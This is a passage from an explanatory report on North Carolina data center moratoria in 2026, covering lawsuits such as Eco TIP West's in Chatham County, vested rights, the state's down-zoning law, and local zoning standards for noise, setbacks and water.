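Opponents had sued again by November, accusing the commissioners of failing to review research thoroughly before they rezoned the land (Laissle's *Stokes County faces new lawsuit over massive data center project* (2026)). On November 23 the board approved a 15-year agreement with the developer, despite calls to leave the decision to the incoming board (WFDD's *Stokes County commissioners approve 15-year agreement for Project Delta* (2026)). The developer said the agreement would benefit both sides. Environmental advocates said it would limit future oversight (Laissle's *Stokes County weighs 15-year agreement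 for controversial data center project* (2026)). Their concern is plausible, since such agreements often fix a project's rules for their full term. New commissioners could then find it hard to change the rules, even if voters had elected them to do so.

### Places that refused or delayed

Fayetteville's council spent the spring undecided between a moratorium and new rules. On April 13 it voted 5 to 4 to stop work on a data center ordinance and have staff prepare a presentation on a moratorium. Two weeks later it voted 6 to 3 to put off the moratorium for 120 days, and people in the audience chanted "shame." That left the city with neither a pause nor new rules until at least late August.

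City officials acknowledged that a developer could apply in the meantime, but staff thought this unlikely because developers were waiting to see what the council would do, according to CityView (2026). If staff were right, the prospect of regulation was discouraging applications without a formal halt, though it could also have prompted a company to apply before the rules changed.

In Guilford County, east of Winston-Salem, residents objected that a proposed six-month moratorium was too short. Laissle (2026) reported in *Guilford County delays data center moratorium* that the commissioners responded in October by postponing the decision. As a result, the moratorium could not block early applications. The board could have adopted six months and extended it later, but the stricter terms for extensions gave residents a reason to ask for a longer pause at the start.

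Sanford and Lee County, southwest of Raleigh, updated their rules without adopting a moratorium. A public notice there said a moratorium would create a "legal quagmire," according to WFDD. Davidson County reached the same result after months of debate, and Forsyth County also rejected a moratorium because of legal concerns.

These communities rejected a pause but took different approaches. Davidson County and Sanford already had new rules to use instead. Stokes County adopted rules that its planning board thought premature. Fayetteville's council postponed the question.

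### What usually follows a 60-day pause?

At least four North Carolina governments adopted 60-day data center pauses in 2026. Durham, Hillsborough and Surry County each extended theirs to a year or more before the 60 days ended. The outcome of the fourth pause, Mount Airy's, is unknown.

Three out of three is a strong pattern, but the sample is small and may be biased. Extending a moratorium requires a hearing and often makes the news, while a pause that expires may be recorded only in the city's own files, so other 60-day pauses may have expired without being reported. Because extensions are often reported, the lack of any report of one in Mount Airy is slight evidence that its pause expired.

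In May 2023, Henderson County, south of Asheville, began a 60-day pause on new cryptocurrency mines because of concerns about noise and energy use. The pause led to permanent rules. According to *North Carolina Moratoria*, the county's code now requires a special use permit for a mine and sets standards for setbacks, noise and operations. The list does not show whether the county finished those rules within the 60 days. Henderson is still the closest precedent for what Mount Airy could have done, because it dealt with a single land use and adopted specific standards.

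Other cryptocurrency pauses from the same period ended differently. McDowell County banned new mines in January 2024. Buncombe County extended its one-year moratorium by another year while it worked on amendments. Madison County's 12-month pause appears to have expired in 2024 without any new rules.

Cherokee County, home of the noisy mine near Murphy, also let its one-year pause on new projects expire. A mine in nearby Marble has since switched to AI computing, and the county had no rules ready for the change. In January 2026, about a year after the moratorium ended, Commissioner Ben Adams asked the board to renew it and add AI data centers. The commissioners did not act, but the county's planning board later began work on a possible ordinance.

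### How many moratoria are there nationwide?

The Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, counted 54 local data center moratoria in a report released on July 29, 2026, according to S&P Global (2026). A tracker cited in May had already counted at least 100, so the two figures cannot both be complete counts of the same thing.

The Bipartisan Policy Center's figure of 54 is probably too low for a full national count. The Southern Coalition for Social Justice counted at least 28 jurisdictions with moratoria in North Carolina alone by mid-July, not including Stokes County. If both counts were complete, more than half of the country's moratoria would have been in one state. More likely, the Bipartisan Policy Center missed many small towns, used an earlier cutoff or applied a narrower definition. Its report drew on discussions with more than 150 people from industry, government and other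 groups, which is a good way to learn about the debate but not to find every town that has voted for a pause.

The number of moratoria can vary considerably depending on which measures are counted. *North Carolina Moratoria* lists 19 measures. Five are older pauses, mainly on cryptocurrency mining, that had expired or been replaced by permanent rules. One is a permanent ban in Clay County, and another was a proposal in Watauga County that still needed confirmation. That leaves 12 data center moratoria in force. Laissle's July figure of at least 12 covers only counties, so it excludes cities and towns such as Charlotte and Canton.

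Even the higher national estimate is a tiny share of the country's roughly 39,000 counties, cities and townships. Pauses are far more common in North Carolina, where 28 pauses would be a little under 5 percent of local governments. Developers announced more than 20 data center projects in the state between the start of 2025 and June 2026, according to Carolina Public Press, which is about the same as the number of pauses. Many of the pauses were therefore a response to what was happening elsewhere in the state.

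Some much larger places have also paused data center development. Montgomery County, Maryland, a suburb of Washington with about a million residents, unanimously approved an 18-month moratorium in the summer of 2026. It applies to facilities that would draw at least 25 megawatts and have not yet received building permits. Council member Evan Glass wanted to know how data centers would affect the Potomac River and electricity rates before the county wrote permanent rules. On July 27, Hillsboro, a center of the technology industry near Portland, became the first community in Oregon to adopt a data center moratorium.

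At least 15 states have considered pauses, according to the Bipartisan Policy Center. In July, New York became the first to impose one on hyperscale data centers, through an executive order by Governor Kathy Hochul. A bill for a similar pause in Maryland had stalled in committee in February. A statewide pause prevents developers from moving to the next county, but it takes the choice away from towns that want a data center.

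### The November ballot measures

On November 3, 2026, voters in 10 states decided 41 local measures on data centers, according to a CNBC count reported in *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (Political Wire, 2026). The measures would restrict construction in various ways, and not all were moratoria. The industry's only win was in Harwood, North Dakota, according to *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects* (Capital B, 2026). Opponents most often objected to utility bills, water use and air pollution.

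These results are better evidence of local opinion than a crowded hearing, because many people vote who would never attend a commissioners' meeting. They suggest that opponents in these places represented more than a vocal minority. But they are a poor guide to national opinion, because data centers were more likely to reach the ballot where people were already fighting over one, and a town that welcomed a project had little reason to hold a vote.

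North Carolina has no general law that lets residents put a local ordinance to a vote, although a few city charters provide for it. Residents who disagree with a board's decision on data centers usually have to persuade its members, elect new ones or sue. In Stokes County, the lawsuit forced a second vote, but the commissioners approved the 15-year agreement before the new board took office.

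## Can a developer defeat a moratorium in court?

A developer can defeat a moratorium in North Carolina if its project was far enough along when the pause began. In September 2026 a state judge ruled for Eco TIP West, a company that planned a 750-megawatt data center in Chatham County and said it had already spent $11 million on the site. A developer who first took an interest in Mount Airy during the city's 60-day pause would have had no earlier work or spending to point to. Its best chance would have been to find a mistake in how the city adopted the pause.

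### How rights vest in North Carolina

A landowner needs vested rights to protect a project from a moratorium, and owning land with favorable zoning does not by itself create them. The simplest way to get them is a building permit. While the permit remains valid, the owner may build what it describes, even if the governing board has since paused that use.

A site-specific vesting plan protects a developer earlier. The developer submits a plan showing what it would build on a particular piece of land. If the local government approves the plan, the rules are normally fixed for two years, or up to five if it agrees. The developer can then pay for engineering and arrange loans without worrying that the rules will change.

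A developer with neither document may still have vested rights if it has spent a substantial amount, in good faith, in reliance on a valid approval. The moratorium statute sets no dollar threshold. Suppose a company pays $3 million for land in January, gets a grading permit in March and spends $2 million on grading by June. If the board adopts a moratorium in July, the company can count the $2 million but not the $3 million, because it had no approval to rely on when it bought the land. It would also struggle to count money it rushed to spend after hearing that a moratorium was coming.

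### Eco TIP West's project in Chatham County

On February 11, 2026, commissioners in Chatham County, west of Raleigh, approved a pause of up to a year on permits for data centers, data processing facilities and cryptocurrency mines in unincorporated areas (Chatham County, 2026). Officials explain on the county's moratorium webpage that they wanted time to study impacts and standards "before any projects are permitted," but Eco TIP West believed the county had already permitted a project.

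The company owns an industrial park of more than 400 acres at Moncure, in the southeast of the county. The commissioners rezoned the area for heavy industry in 2018 to attract large employers. According to Eco TIP West LLC's *Complaint* (2026), which the company filed in the county's superior court on April 23, Duke Energy studied the project in January 2025 and found that it could supply the power, which it expected to deliver between 2028 and 2030.

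In the fall of 2025, Duke asked for proof that the zoning allowed a data center. On October 29, the developer's lawyer told the county attorney that the project would lose its place in Duke's queue without a letter by 5:30 that afternoon. Planning staff issued a "zoning interpretation" the same day. In an addendum on October 30, they confirmed that data processing was a by-right use on the site because the local utility could provide water and sewer service.

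Less than three months later, on January 20, the commissioners added a moratorium to their agenda at the start of a meeting. When they asked about legal risks, the county manager said he or she saw none unless there were active applications or projects, and that the county had no such applications or projects. Eco TIP West alleged in its complaint that the manager had known of its plans since October, and that commissioners had arranged the moratorium privately with opponents of data centers. It made the second allegation "upon information and belief," and was still waiting for the county's emails when it sued.

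At the hearing on February 11, twelve people spoke for the moratorium and four against. The opponents included the company's manager, Kirk Bradley, and its lawyer, who described the spending and told the commissioners that the project was exempt. The board adopted the moratorium unanimously without discussing the exemption.

The company asked again in writing. On March 17 the county attorney replied that the planning department had reviewed the request and found the project was not exempt. The reply, as the company quotes it, gives no reasons. The county had not formally responded in court when North State Journal's *Chatham County faces lawsuit over data center moratorium* reported on the case the week after the company sued.

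### The claim to vested rights

Eco TIP West argued that its project was exempt because it had spent $11.3 million in reliance on earlier approvals. It attached invoices and listed 21 approvals from local governments and state agencies, all from 2022 and 2023. The approvals covered work such as demolition, grading, stormwater controls, water and sewer lines, a driveway and a sign.

A factory would need the same work, and the company itself describes the site as a park for manufacturers and other industry. The county could therefore argue that the money was spent preparing the land for any tenant and created no special right to build a data center. Eco TIP West pointed out that the state's definition of development includes demolition and grading. That helps show that development had begun, but it does not settle which project the permits protected.

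The October 2025 letter could not have prompted spending in 2022 and 2023. The company instead argued that the letter was itself a permit, which gave it vested rights without any spending. It noted that the county had given the document a permit number and that nobody had appealed within 30 days. It cited *S.T. Wooten v. Town of Zebulon*, a 2011 state Court of Appeals decision, to argue that such a determination becomes binding.

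A weakness in this argument is that state law defines a development approval as one an owner must have before starting development, but Eco TIP West asked for the letter because Duke wanted it. The letter confirmed what the ordinance allowed in October 2025, and a county can be bound by its reading of a rule without promising never to change the rule.

The company also relied on permit choice. It had submitted a site plan to the county's appearance commission at 3:09 p.m. on February 11, hours before the vote, and staff later removed the plan from the commission's agenda. But the company acknowledges in its complaint that the zoning ordinance did not require this review and that the commission could not deny the plan, so a court might not count it as a permit application. Under the moratorium statute, even a valid application would only determine which rules apply once processing resumes.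 Eco TIP West argued that permit choice would be meaningless if the company had to wait.

### The attack on the moratorium itself

Other claims asked the court to void the whole ordinance, which would have helped every developer in the county. The best of them concerned alternatives to a moratorium, which the ordinance must list, with the reasons for rejecting them. Chatham's ordinance, as the company quotes it, has one sentence on this, which states in effect that the county had looked for alternatives and found none. At the hearing, Bradley had told the commissioners that there were other ways to regulate data centers.

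The company's argument about the ordinance's wording was much weaker. It claimed that the commissioners had paused the approval of "new zoning regulation[s]" instead of development approvals, which would make the measure useless. But under the clause it quoted, the pause expires by February 11, 2027, "or on approval of new zoning regulation[s]," which most naturally means that the pause would end early if the county finished its rules. Another sentence in the ordinance applies the pause to all development approvals.

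Eco TIP West also objected to the moratorium's length. County staff planned to spend four months on study and six to eight months amending the zoning text, while the company said the amendment could take less than 90 days. The county manager had suggested a pause of six to eight months in total, which made a one-year pause harder to defend.

The complaint also argued that the county could not pause development to write rules about water or electricity because it had no authority over either. *North Carolina Moratoria* lists broader county findings, including noise, pollution, electronic waste and gaps in its zoning categories. If that list is accurate, the county had a stronger defense than the complaint suggests, because zoning can address noise and land uses its categories don't yet cover.

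The company's broadest claim was that the moratorium violated the state's limits on down-zoning. State law bars a local government from even initiating a down-zoning without the owners' written consent, and the company argued that a pause meant to end a by-right use initiates one. If courts accepted this argument, few local governments that allow data centers by right could pause them while writing stricter rules. That result would be hard to reconcile with a statute that authorizes moratoria, although a court might still block the stricter rules.

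Finally, the company sought attorney's fees and damages for a violation of its constitutional right to due process. The complaint lists damages of more than $25,000, which is standard wording in North Carolina lawsuits, not an estimate of the loss. The fees are a more predictable risk because a court must award them if a local government violated the permit choice rule or an unambiguous limit on its authority.

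### What the judge decided

Law360, a legal news service, headlined its report on the September ruling *NC Judge Exempts Data Center Developer From 1-Year Ban*, but wrote in the summary that the judge "rejected" the moratorium. If the judge only exempted that developer, the pause still applies to others in the county until February 2027. If the judge struck down the ordinance, anyone can apply.

The judge more likely exempted the company from the moratorium, because the headline is specific and "rejected" could loosely describe such a ruling. It is unclear which of the company's arguments persuaded the judge or whether the county has appealed.

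The judge's reasons matter to other towns. Few developers will be able to repeat the argument if the judge relied on the $11 million. But if the judge treated the zoning letter as a permit, a developer elsewhere could protect a project at little expense by requesting a similar letter from the planning department. A trial judge's ruling does not bind judges in other cases, so only an appeal could settle the question across the state.

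On October 28 the chair of Chatham's board, Amanda Robertson, spoke at an event held to urge Governor Josh Stein to halt data center construction statewide (Taylor, 2026, *Chatham County Leaders and Environmental Activists Call for Statewide Data Center Moratorium*). A statewide halt would cover land where local pauses had failed or expired, but it might not stop Eco TIP West, since the company could assert its vested rights against the state too.

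### Counties that weighed the risk

Shortly after the Chatham ruling, Forsyth County's commissioners turned down a moratorium around October 1 because their attorney had raised legal concerns, Laissle reported. The ruling may have influenced that advice, but an attorney could have given the same warning based on the statute alone. Forsyth also lost less by going without a moratorium than some counties would have, because the Drox Group's project in Rural Hall needed a rezoning, which the commissioners could still refuse.

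Commissioners in Chowan County, in the northeast, risked a lawsuit in November when they voted 3 to 2 for a data center moratorium that lasts until November 2027 (Layton, 2026, *Chowan commissioners approve one-year moratorium on data centers*). Opponents raised that risk and questioned the moratorium's length.

A board can reduce that chance by exempting existing projects from the start. Rowan County and Charlotte did this, which left the developers of those projects with much less to sue over.

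### Lawsuits in other states

Hill County, in rural North Texas, kept its moratorium for only about three weeks. Its commissioners voted 3 to 2 on May 12, 2026, to adopt a pause of up to a year, although the county attorney questioned its legality at the meeting. On May 27, the developer RCM Hill sued in federal court for $100 million. RCM Hill's *Plaintiff's Original Complaint* (2026) describes plans for a 1,235-megawatt data center and contracts to buy more than 800 acres at about $100,000 an acre. The company argued that the county had exceeded its powers and that the delay threatened its application to connect to the grid.

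*Facing a Federal Lawsuit, Hill County Repeals Blanket Pause* (K&L Gates, 2026) reports that the commissioners unanimously rescinded the pause in early June in response to the suit. They replaced it with a checklist that requires developers to provide information on water use, traffic, noise and economic effects, and to notify nearby residents and local media, according to FOX 26 Houston's *Texas county lifts data center moratorium amid pressure from developer lawsuit*. Shane Brassell, who heads the county's governing body, still considered the moratorium a success. He told Taylor Goldenstein of *The Texas Tribune* that some of the less desirable projects had left the county.

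Hill County's retreat is a poor guide to what would happen in North Carolina. Texas cities have zoning power, but counties there typically cannot block development, so RCM Hill could challenge the county's authority to adopt any pause. North Carolina gives that authority to both cities and counties, so a developer in Mount Airy would have to show that the city had used its authority incorrectly or that the pause did not apply to the developer's project.

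In October a federal judge in Tennessee dismissed a developer's challenge to another data center moratorium. The judge found, among other things, that the suit was inconsistent about what kind of property interest the developer had, according to Law360's *Tenn. Judge Tosses Developer's Data Centers Moratorium Suit*. Due process claims like Eco TIP West's depend on a property interest, and state law determines whether a developer has one. In Tennessee, rights generally vest when a local government approves a development plan or, if the project needs no plan, issues a building permit. The dismissal was without prejudice, so the developer can correct the complaint and file again.

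Some cases end in a settlement that leaves the legal question open. In March 2026, Lowell, Massachusetts, banned new and expanded data centers for 360 days, and Markley, which already ran one there, sued. According to GBH (2026), the two sides agreed that Markley could go ahead with expansion plans that predated the ban. In August, a court nonetheless ordered a pause in the expansion. Like Eco TIP West, Markley had plans older than the moratorium, and the settlement covered only those plans.

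### Could a developer have beaten Mount Airy's pause?

Most of Eco TIP West's claims would have been weak in Mount Airy. A developer who has no permit and has spent no money relying on one has no vested rights, and without them a claim for damages would probably fail too. Permit choice would help only a developer who had applied before July 16. The moratorium's length would also be hard to challenge, since even Eco TIP West accepted that writing new rules could take up to 90 days.

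But a landowner can have a claim even when the city knows of no applicant. Chatham's manager also told the commissioners that no active project would prevent a moratorium. The closest parallel in Mount Airy is the Piedmont Triad West Corporate Park, which the local economic development partnership advertises as "shovel-ready." An owner there who had paid for grading and utility lines under earlier permits could make an argument similar to Eco TIP West's without ever having applied to build a data center, but would have the same difficulty showing that the permits protected that use.

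A landowner could bring the down-zoning claim only if the city's ordinance already allowed data centers by right on that land. The owner could then argue, as Eco TIP West did, that the pause initiated a down-zoning, even if the owner had not spent any money.

Procedural errors were the more realistic danger, because the city has to prove that it followed the statute. A newspaper notice published on July 10 would have been a day late. A developer could also object to an ordinance that dismissed the alternatives in one sentence, as Chatham's did, or that left out the end date or the schedule of work. A drafter could avoid these errors by following the statute line by line, but a city adopting its first moratorium quickly could easily make one.

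Few developers would have had a reason to sue during the pause. The Chatham case took more than four months from complaint to ruling, even though the company asked for an expedited hearing. Mount Airy's 60-day pause would have expired in less than half that time, and a court would probably decline to rule on an expired pause unless the result still affected someone.

A missed notice in July could matter if the city had turned a developer away in August and then adopted stricter rules. State law lets an applicant choose the older rules if the local government wrongly denied a permit before changing them. The developer could argue that the missed notice made the pause void, so refusing the application was a wrongful denial. If a court agreed, the developer could choose the older rules for that project.

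Extending the pause would have been riskier, because the city would have needed to identify new facts. Edenton may face this problem soon. Its town council unanimously adopted a 60-day moratorium on November 10, and members indicated they might extend it while working on rules with Chowan County, according to Albemarle Observer's *Edenton approves data center moratorium as residents call for stronger safeguards* (2026). If they do, a developer could quote those remarks as evidence that the council expected from the start to need more than 60 days.

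## What can a town do when its pause ends?

A town can let its pause expire, extend it or amend its zoning ordinance. Only an amendment gives the town lasting rules on data centers. A town whose ordinance has never mentioned data centers has the most freedom to write those rules, because a December 2024 state law makes it hard to remove a use that an ordinance already allows. The state could also take over part of the decision, but a statewide pause that three House members proposed in 2026 never reached a floor vote.

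### Letting the pause expire or extending it

Some zoning ordinances prohibit every use they do not list. A town with such an ordinance can let a pause expire at little risk, because a developer would need a text amendment or a rezoning before building a data center, and the governing board could refuse. In a town where staff can approve a data center as a warehouse, a developer could apply the day after the pause ends.

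*Planning and Zoning Law Bulletin No. 36* (Joyce, Lovelady and Morris, 2026) describes two changes the legislature made in 2025 that weaken a town's position once its pause ends. Local governments can no longer make a developer wait before refiling a rejected request, so a board that refuses a rezoning in March could face the same request in April. If a site lies in two jurisdictions, its owner can also choose to put the whole project under the one that contains most of the land. Suppose a developer wanted to build on 100 acres, with 60 in Mount Airy's jurisdiction and 40 in Surry County's. If the city's pause had expired, the owner might be able to use the city's rules for all 100 acres, even though the county's pause covers the other 40.

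An extension keeps applications out for longer, but the board must have taken the steps it promised and must identify new facts. A detailed schedule makes it easier to show which steps were taken. Kings Mountain, a city west of Charlotte, adopted a 182-day pause in February 2026. Its staff scheduled five planning board meetings before bringing amendments to the council on August 25, according to *North Carolina Moratoria*. A city that fell behind after three of those meetings could at least show a court what it had finished.

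### Defining a data center

A careless definition in an amendment can prohibit more than the town intended. In October 2023 the council of Waynesville, in Haywood County in the western mountains, reviewed a draft aimed at noisy cryptocurrency mines. Two council members worried that it would also prohibit ordinary data centers. The council then created separate categories, according to *Haywood County and Waynesville look to stay ahead of cryptocurrency mining*, an article in The Smoky Mountain News. It banned cryptocurrency mines throughout the town but allowed data centers in one district. It defined data centers as facilities that "exist for the sole purpose of storing, processing or sharing data or applications," which leaves out a server room in a bank or courthouse.

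Neither Waynesville's definition nor Charlotte's has size classes. Charlotte applies its definition to telephone switching systems as well as cloud storage and server farms. A town that wants to treat a small telephone building differently from a hyperscale campus has to set a size threshold.

Cities in other states have classified data centers by both floor area and power. Ordinance text from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, defines a "major" data center as one with more than 25,000 square feet or more than 5 megawatts, and a hyperscale data center as one with more than 250,000 square feet or more than 50 megawatts. In Birmingham, Alabama, the hyperscale class starts above 200,000 square feet or 30 megawatts, according to Alabama Political Reporter (2026). A 40-megawatt data center in a 150,000-square-foot building would be hyperscale in Birmingham but not in Little Rock.

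A rule triggered by either floor area or power demand covers AI facilities that draw a lot of power in a small building. Little Rock also counts outdoor equipment as floor area and classifies a data center as hyperscale if it has more than one principal building on a parcel. The building rule stops a developer from avoiding the strictest requirements by dividing a campus into several modest buildings, though it could also classify two very small buildings as hyperscale.

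### Choosing the districts and the kind of approval

Waynesville allows standalone data centers only in its commercial-industrial district. In a 2024 memo, Buncombe County staff favored putting them in commercial districts because governments, businesses and institutions need them for their daily work. Either choice keeps data centers out of residential districts, but they can still end up next to homes where the districts meet.

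Salisbury requires a separate council vote for each data center site. In October 2025 Trammell Crow, a property developer, applied for a text amendment on behalf of Flexential, which planned a 55-megawatt data center of about 400,000 square feet. The City of Salisbury's *Responses to Questions from Community Meeting* (2026) explains that the city's ordinance required staff to process the application. Staff consulted cities that already had data centers and held a public meeting in April. The council adopted an amendment on June 2, about eight months after the application.

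GatherGov's *Development News for Salisbury, North Carolina* (2026), an AI-generated summary of council meetings, reports that the amendment limits a data center to 60 megawatts and requires a 500-foot setback from residential areas and a 60-foot buffer. Flexential's project is 5 megawatts under the limit, so the council may well have chosen the limit with that project in mind. The limit still excludes anything the size of the hyperscale campuses that alarm residents elsewhere.

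Each project in Salisbury also needs a conditional rezoning. Staff preferred this to a special use permit, which in Salisbury is decided by an appointed board of adjustment. Elected officials decide conditional rezonings, and the approved master plan becomes part of the zoning for that land. If Flexential later wanted to make substantial changes, it would have to repeat the whole process.

Developers have reason to prefer a special use permit, and by-right approval is even more predictable. A town that hopes to attract small data centers could allow them by right and require a council vote only for larger ones.

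### Noise and distance

Randolph County, south of Greensboro, adopted unusually detailed data center standards in August 2026 (Randolph Hub, *Randolph County Commissioners Adopt Data Center Restrictions After Packed, Hours-Long Public Hearing*, 2026). More than 30 people spoke at the public hearing, most of them against allowing data centers at all. The commissioners added a conditional rezoning requirement during the meeting.

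A developer there must hire an acoustic engineer to measure the background noise before construction. Once the data center is running, noise at the property line may not exceed the background level or 60 decibels, whichever is greater. In a rural area with a nighttime background of 40 decibels, the data center could produce 60, which most people would hear as about four times as loud. A town that wanted to protect quiet areas would need a lower fixed limit or a cap on the increase over the background level.

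Brian Munley, a physician who lives in the county, told the commissioners that sound surveys often leave out low frequencies. Randolph's study must analyze individual frequencies, which should help identify a hum, but the limit is still a single decibel figure.

Haywood County considered a noise limit but dropped it. The county had no noise limit for other industries, and its planning board concluded that it could not lawfully single out one industry, according to Government Technology's *Haywood County, N.C., Considers Regulating Cryptomining Noise*. The board relied on distance instead, and since November 2023, data centers and cryptocurrency mines under the county's jurisdiction have had to be at least 750 feet from their property lines.

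A setback that large works as a minimum lot size. On a square site, 750 feet on every side takes up about 52 acres before there is room for a building. A square, one-story building of 400,000 square feet, the floor area planned in Salisbury, would need about 104 acres, and one of 10,000 square feet would need about 59. Small data centers therefore need far more land relative to their size than large ones do, and the rule may exclude nearly all of them in a mountain county with little flat land.

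A long setback also reduces noise less than people might expect. A machine that measures 70 decibels at 100 feet would measure about 56 at Salisbury's 500 feet and between 52 and 53 at Haywood's 750. Haywood officials had visited Cherokee County, where noise from the cryptocurrency mines carried well beyond 750 feet. A town that wants to control noise would do better to combine a setback with a decibel limit.

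### Water, power and generators

Randolph County and Birmingham require closed-loop cooling, and Salisbury's draft rules did too. Randolph also makes developers disclose their water source and estimated daily use, which should show when a closed-loop design still relies on an evaporative tower.

A limit in gallons would be more direct. Flexential plans to cool its Salisbury building with air and expects to use less than 1,000 gallons of water a day, for restrooms and landscaping. A 55-megawatt facility with evaporative cooling would use roughly 550,000 gallons a day. A limit of 10,000 gallons a day would allow Flexential's design and rule out the evaporatively cooled facility without naming any technology.

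Salisbury's council could enforce its 60-megawatt limit by requiring the operator, as a condition of approval, to submit each year the peak demand shown on its utility bills.

Randolph County lets data centers run generators only during outages and for up to four hours of testing a month, or 48 hours a year. Flexential told Salisbury it would test its generators for fewer than 50 hours a year, so the testing limit would hardly affect an ordinary operator. Randolph also requires a data center to connect to the grid before it receives a final certificate of occupancy. This requirement matters more, because it would rule out plans like that of Project Delta in Stokes County, whose developer intended to run on its own generators until Duke could connect it.

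Randolph also planned for data centers that close. If one stops operating for 12 months in a row, the county treats it as abandoned unless the owner shows an intent to resume. The developer must post a bond or similar guarantee for the estimated cost of removal plus 10 percent, and an engineer must update the estimate every five years.

| Place | Where a developer can build | Distance | Other limits |
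|---|---|---|---|
| Salisbury | On sites the council approves through a conditional rezoning | 500 feet from residential areas, with a 60-foot buffer | 60 megawatts |
| Randolph County | On sites the commissioners approve through a conditional rezoning | Impact study covering 1,000 feet around outdoor equipment | 60 decibels or the background level; closed-loop cooling; generators for emergencies and testing |
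| Haywood County | On sites that meet its high-impact ordinance | 750 feet from property lines | Restrictions on water and energy use |
| Waynesville | In the commercial-industrial district | None reported | Cryptocurrency mines banned |
| Clay County | Commercial data centers only below 2 megawatts | None reported | Exemptions for government and incidental uses |

### Can a local government ban data centers?

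On January 8, 2026, Clay County, in the state's far southwest, banned commercial data centers with a peak demand of 2 megawatts or more. Long reports in *Board takes step to prohibit these kinds of commercial projects* that the vote was unanimous and that everyone who spoke on the ban at the hearing supported it. The county exempted government facilities and computers that a business uses for its own operations. The ban does not apply in the town of Hayesville or its extraterritorial jurisdiction.

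North Carolina's courts have not settled whether a local government can ban a lawful business entirely. They came close in a case about Hillsborough, which had amended its ordinances to ban asphalt plants. Courts normally presume that an ordinance is valid unless a challenger proves otherwise. The Court of Appeals proposed dropping that presumption for total bans, so that the town would have to show a legitimate public purpose. The state Supreme Court then decided the case on other grounds and vacated that part of the decision, according to the UNC School of Government's *Does Zoning Have to Provide a Place for Everything?*.

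At least a dozen speakers at Randolph County's August hearing asked the county to go further and adopt a moratorium. Ben Morgan, the county's attorney, told residents that the board could pass an ordinance banning all data centers but that a court would probably overturn it. The county aimed to be as restrictive as the law allows.

Clay County could answer that its ban is not total, because it allows commercial data centers below 2 megawatts. A developer would reply that no cloud or AI company could run a useful site that small. The county would then need evidence of harm, and it has some from neighboring Cherokee County, where Clay residents had seen the trouble a cryptocurrency mine caused.

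Clay County cited section 160D-701, part of the state's zoning law, as its authority for the ban. WUNC's *Town of Canton is the latest to consider banning crypto mining* (2026) reports that Haywood County officials believed they could not ban the industry because their county has no zoning. If Clay's ban is a zoning rule that amended earlier zoning, the limits on down-zoning may apply to it too.

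Clay's ordinance also allows a variance, or individual exception, in extraordinary circumstances. That provision may not help in court, because state law bars boards from using a zoning variance to permit a prohibited use. Waynesville's approach is safer for a town that wants few data centers. It allows them in one district, so an opponent could not call the rule a total ban.

### The down-zoning law

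Before December 2024, a local government could down-zone land without the owner's consent, although a resident could not request this for a neighbor's land. Session Law 2024-57, a disaster recovery act, ended that power. Local governments now need written consent from every owner whose property a down-zoning amendment covers, so a single owner can block a change that affects hundreds. The rule applies to any amendment that reduces the density or uses allowed on land, or creates a nonconforming building or use outside a residential district.

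Legislators filed at least a dozen local bills in 2025 to exempt particular communities from the law, and others to restore local authority statewide. Joyce and colleagues found that only the town of Mills River had obtained an exemption, which let it adopt a new development ordinance. The law was otherwise unchanged in February 2026. It still worried local officials in September, when UNC School of Government faculty taught a workshop, *Data Centers and Zoning in North Carolina* (2026), whose main questions included the down-zoning limits.

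The law applies only to zoning, so a city can change an ordinance that rests on a different power, such as a general noise ordinance, without owners' consent. Haywood's high-impact ordinance might also fall outside the law because the county has no zoning, but a court could decide that an ordinance controlling where an industry may locate is in effect zoning.

A town might also be able to replace the zoning map for its whole jurisdiction, because the statute's definition of a rezoning excludes that. But a new map usually comes with new text, and the down-zoning law also covers text amendments. Mills River's request for an exemption suggests that its officials doubted that a full rewrite would be safe.

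### Two towns under the same law

Suppose a town allows data centers by right in an industrial district with 40 landowners, and its council wants to stop allowing them there. If 39 owners consent and one refuses, the council cannot change the rules for the whole district. It could rezone the 39 owners' land separately, but the owner who refused could still build a data center and would have no local competition.

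Ashby's council might instead keep data centers on the list but require a special use permit. The statute does not clearly address this. The town could argue that it still permits the use, while an owner could argue that losing automatic approval amounts to losing the use. Requiring a conditional rezoning would be harder to defend, because nobody could build until the council voted to change the zoning.

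New noise and water standards would be safer because they don't change which uses are permitted. But if Ashby already had a data center that exceeded the new noise limit, the limit could make it nonconforming, and the town would need the data center owner's consent. A very large setback could also lead to a dispute over whether the town had reduced the density of development.

Charlotte, which allows data centers by right and already has several in operation, has all of these problems. Axios reported in May that the city's staff might "need to get creative."

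A second town, Millbrook, has a zoning ordinance that does not mention data centers. Its council amends the ordinance to define them and allow them in one district with a special use permit. The down-zoning law refers to permitted uses "specified in a zoning ordinance," so Millbrook can argue that it removed no such use, because its ordinance had never specified data centers. The argument is strongest if the ordinance prohibited unlisted uses, because the amendment then gives landowners a use they lacked.

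Millbrook would be less secure if its staff had been treating data centers as warehouses. An owner in a warehouse district could then claim that the town had allowed data centers there all along, especially if the owner had a written interpretation. Joyce and colleagues list newly created land uses among the questions the law left open. Still, Millbrook has much more freedom than Ashby to restrict data centers, but only until someone obtains an interpretation or a permit.

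Mount Airy is probably closer to Millbrook, judging by the gaps that Surry County and other small places found in their own rules. The city's table of permitted uses, and any clause on unlisted uses, would show whether this is right.

### Bills in the 2026 legislative session

House Bill 1189, which Representatives Loftis, Ward and Harrison filed on April 30, 2026, would have stopped state agencies and local governments from issuing permits for data centers designed for 100 megawatts or more. The halt would have run from August 1, 2026, to August 1, 2028, according to UNC School of Government's *Bill Summary for H 1189 (2025-2026)* (2026). The bill would also have given the North Carolina Collaboratory, a research body at the University of North Carolina, $200,000 to study the effects on the grid, water, air, noise and property values. The Collaboratory's report would have been due in December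 2027, leaving lawmakers eight months to act before the halt ended.

The bill never left the House Rules Committee, Carolina Journal reported, and its starting date has passed. Supporters will need a new bill in the session that begins in January 2027. Even if the original bill had become law, towns would have needed their own rules for smaller projects, such as Flexential's 55-megawatt one in Salisbury.

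Senate Bill 730, the proposed ratepayer protection law, got further. The House passed it and returned it to the Senate, where it had been in the Rules Committee since June 8. A town that waits for the bill before writing any rules could wait a long time. Besides protecting household electric bills, it would require sound assessments for data centers of at least 100 megawatts and direct state regulators to set standards for water use. Randolph County's commissioners plan another hearing on data centers once the Senate decides on the bill, or sooner if someone applies to build one.

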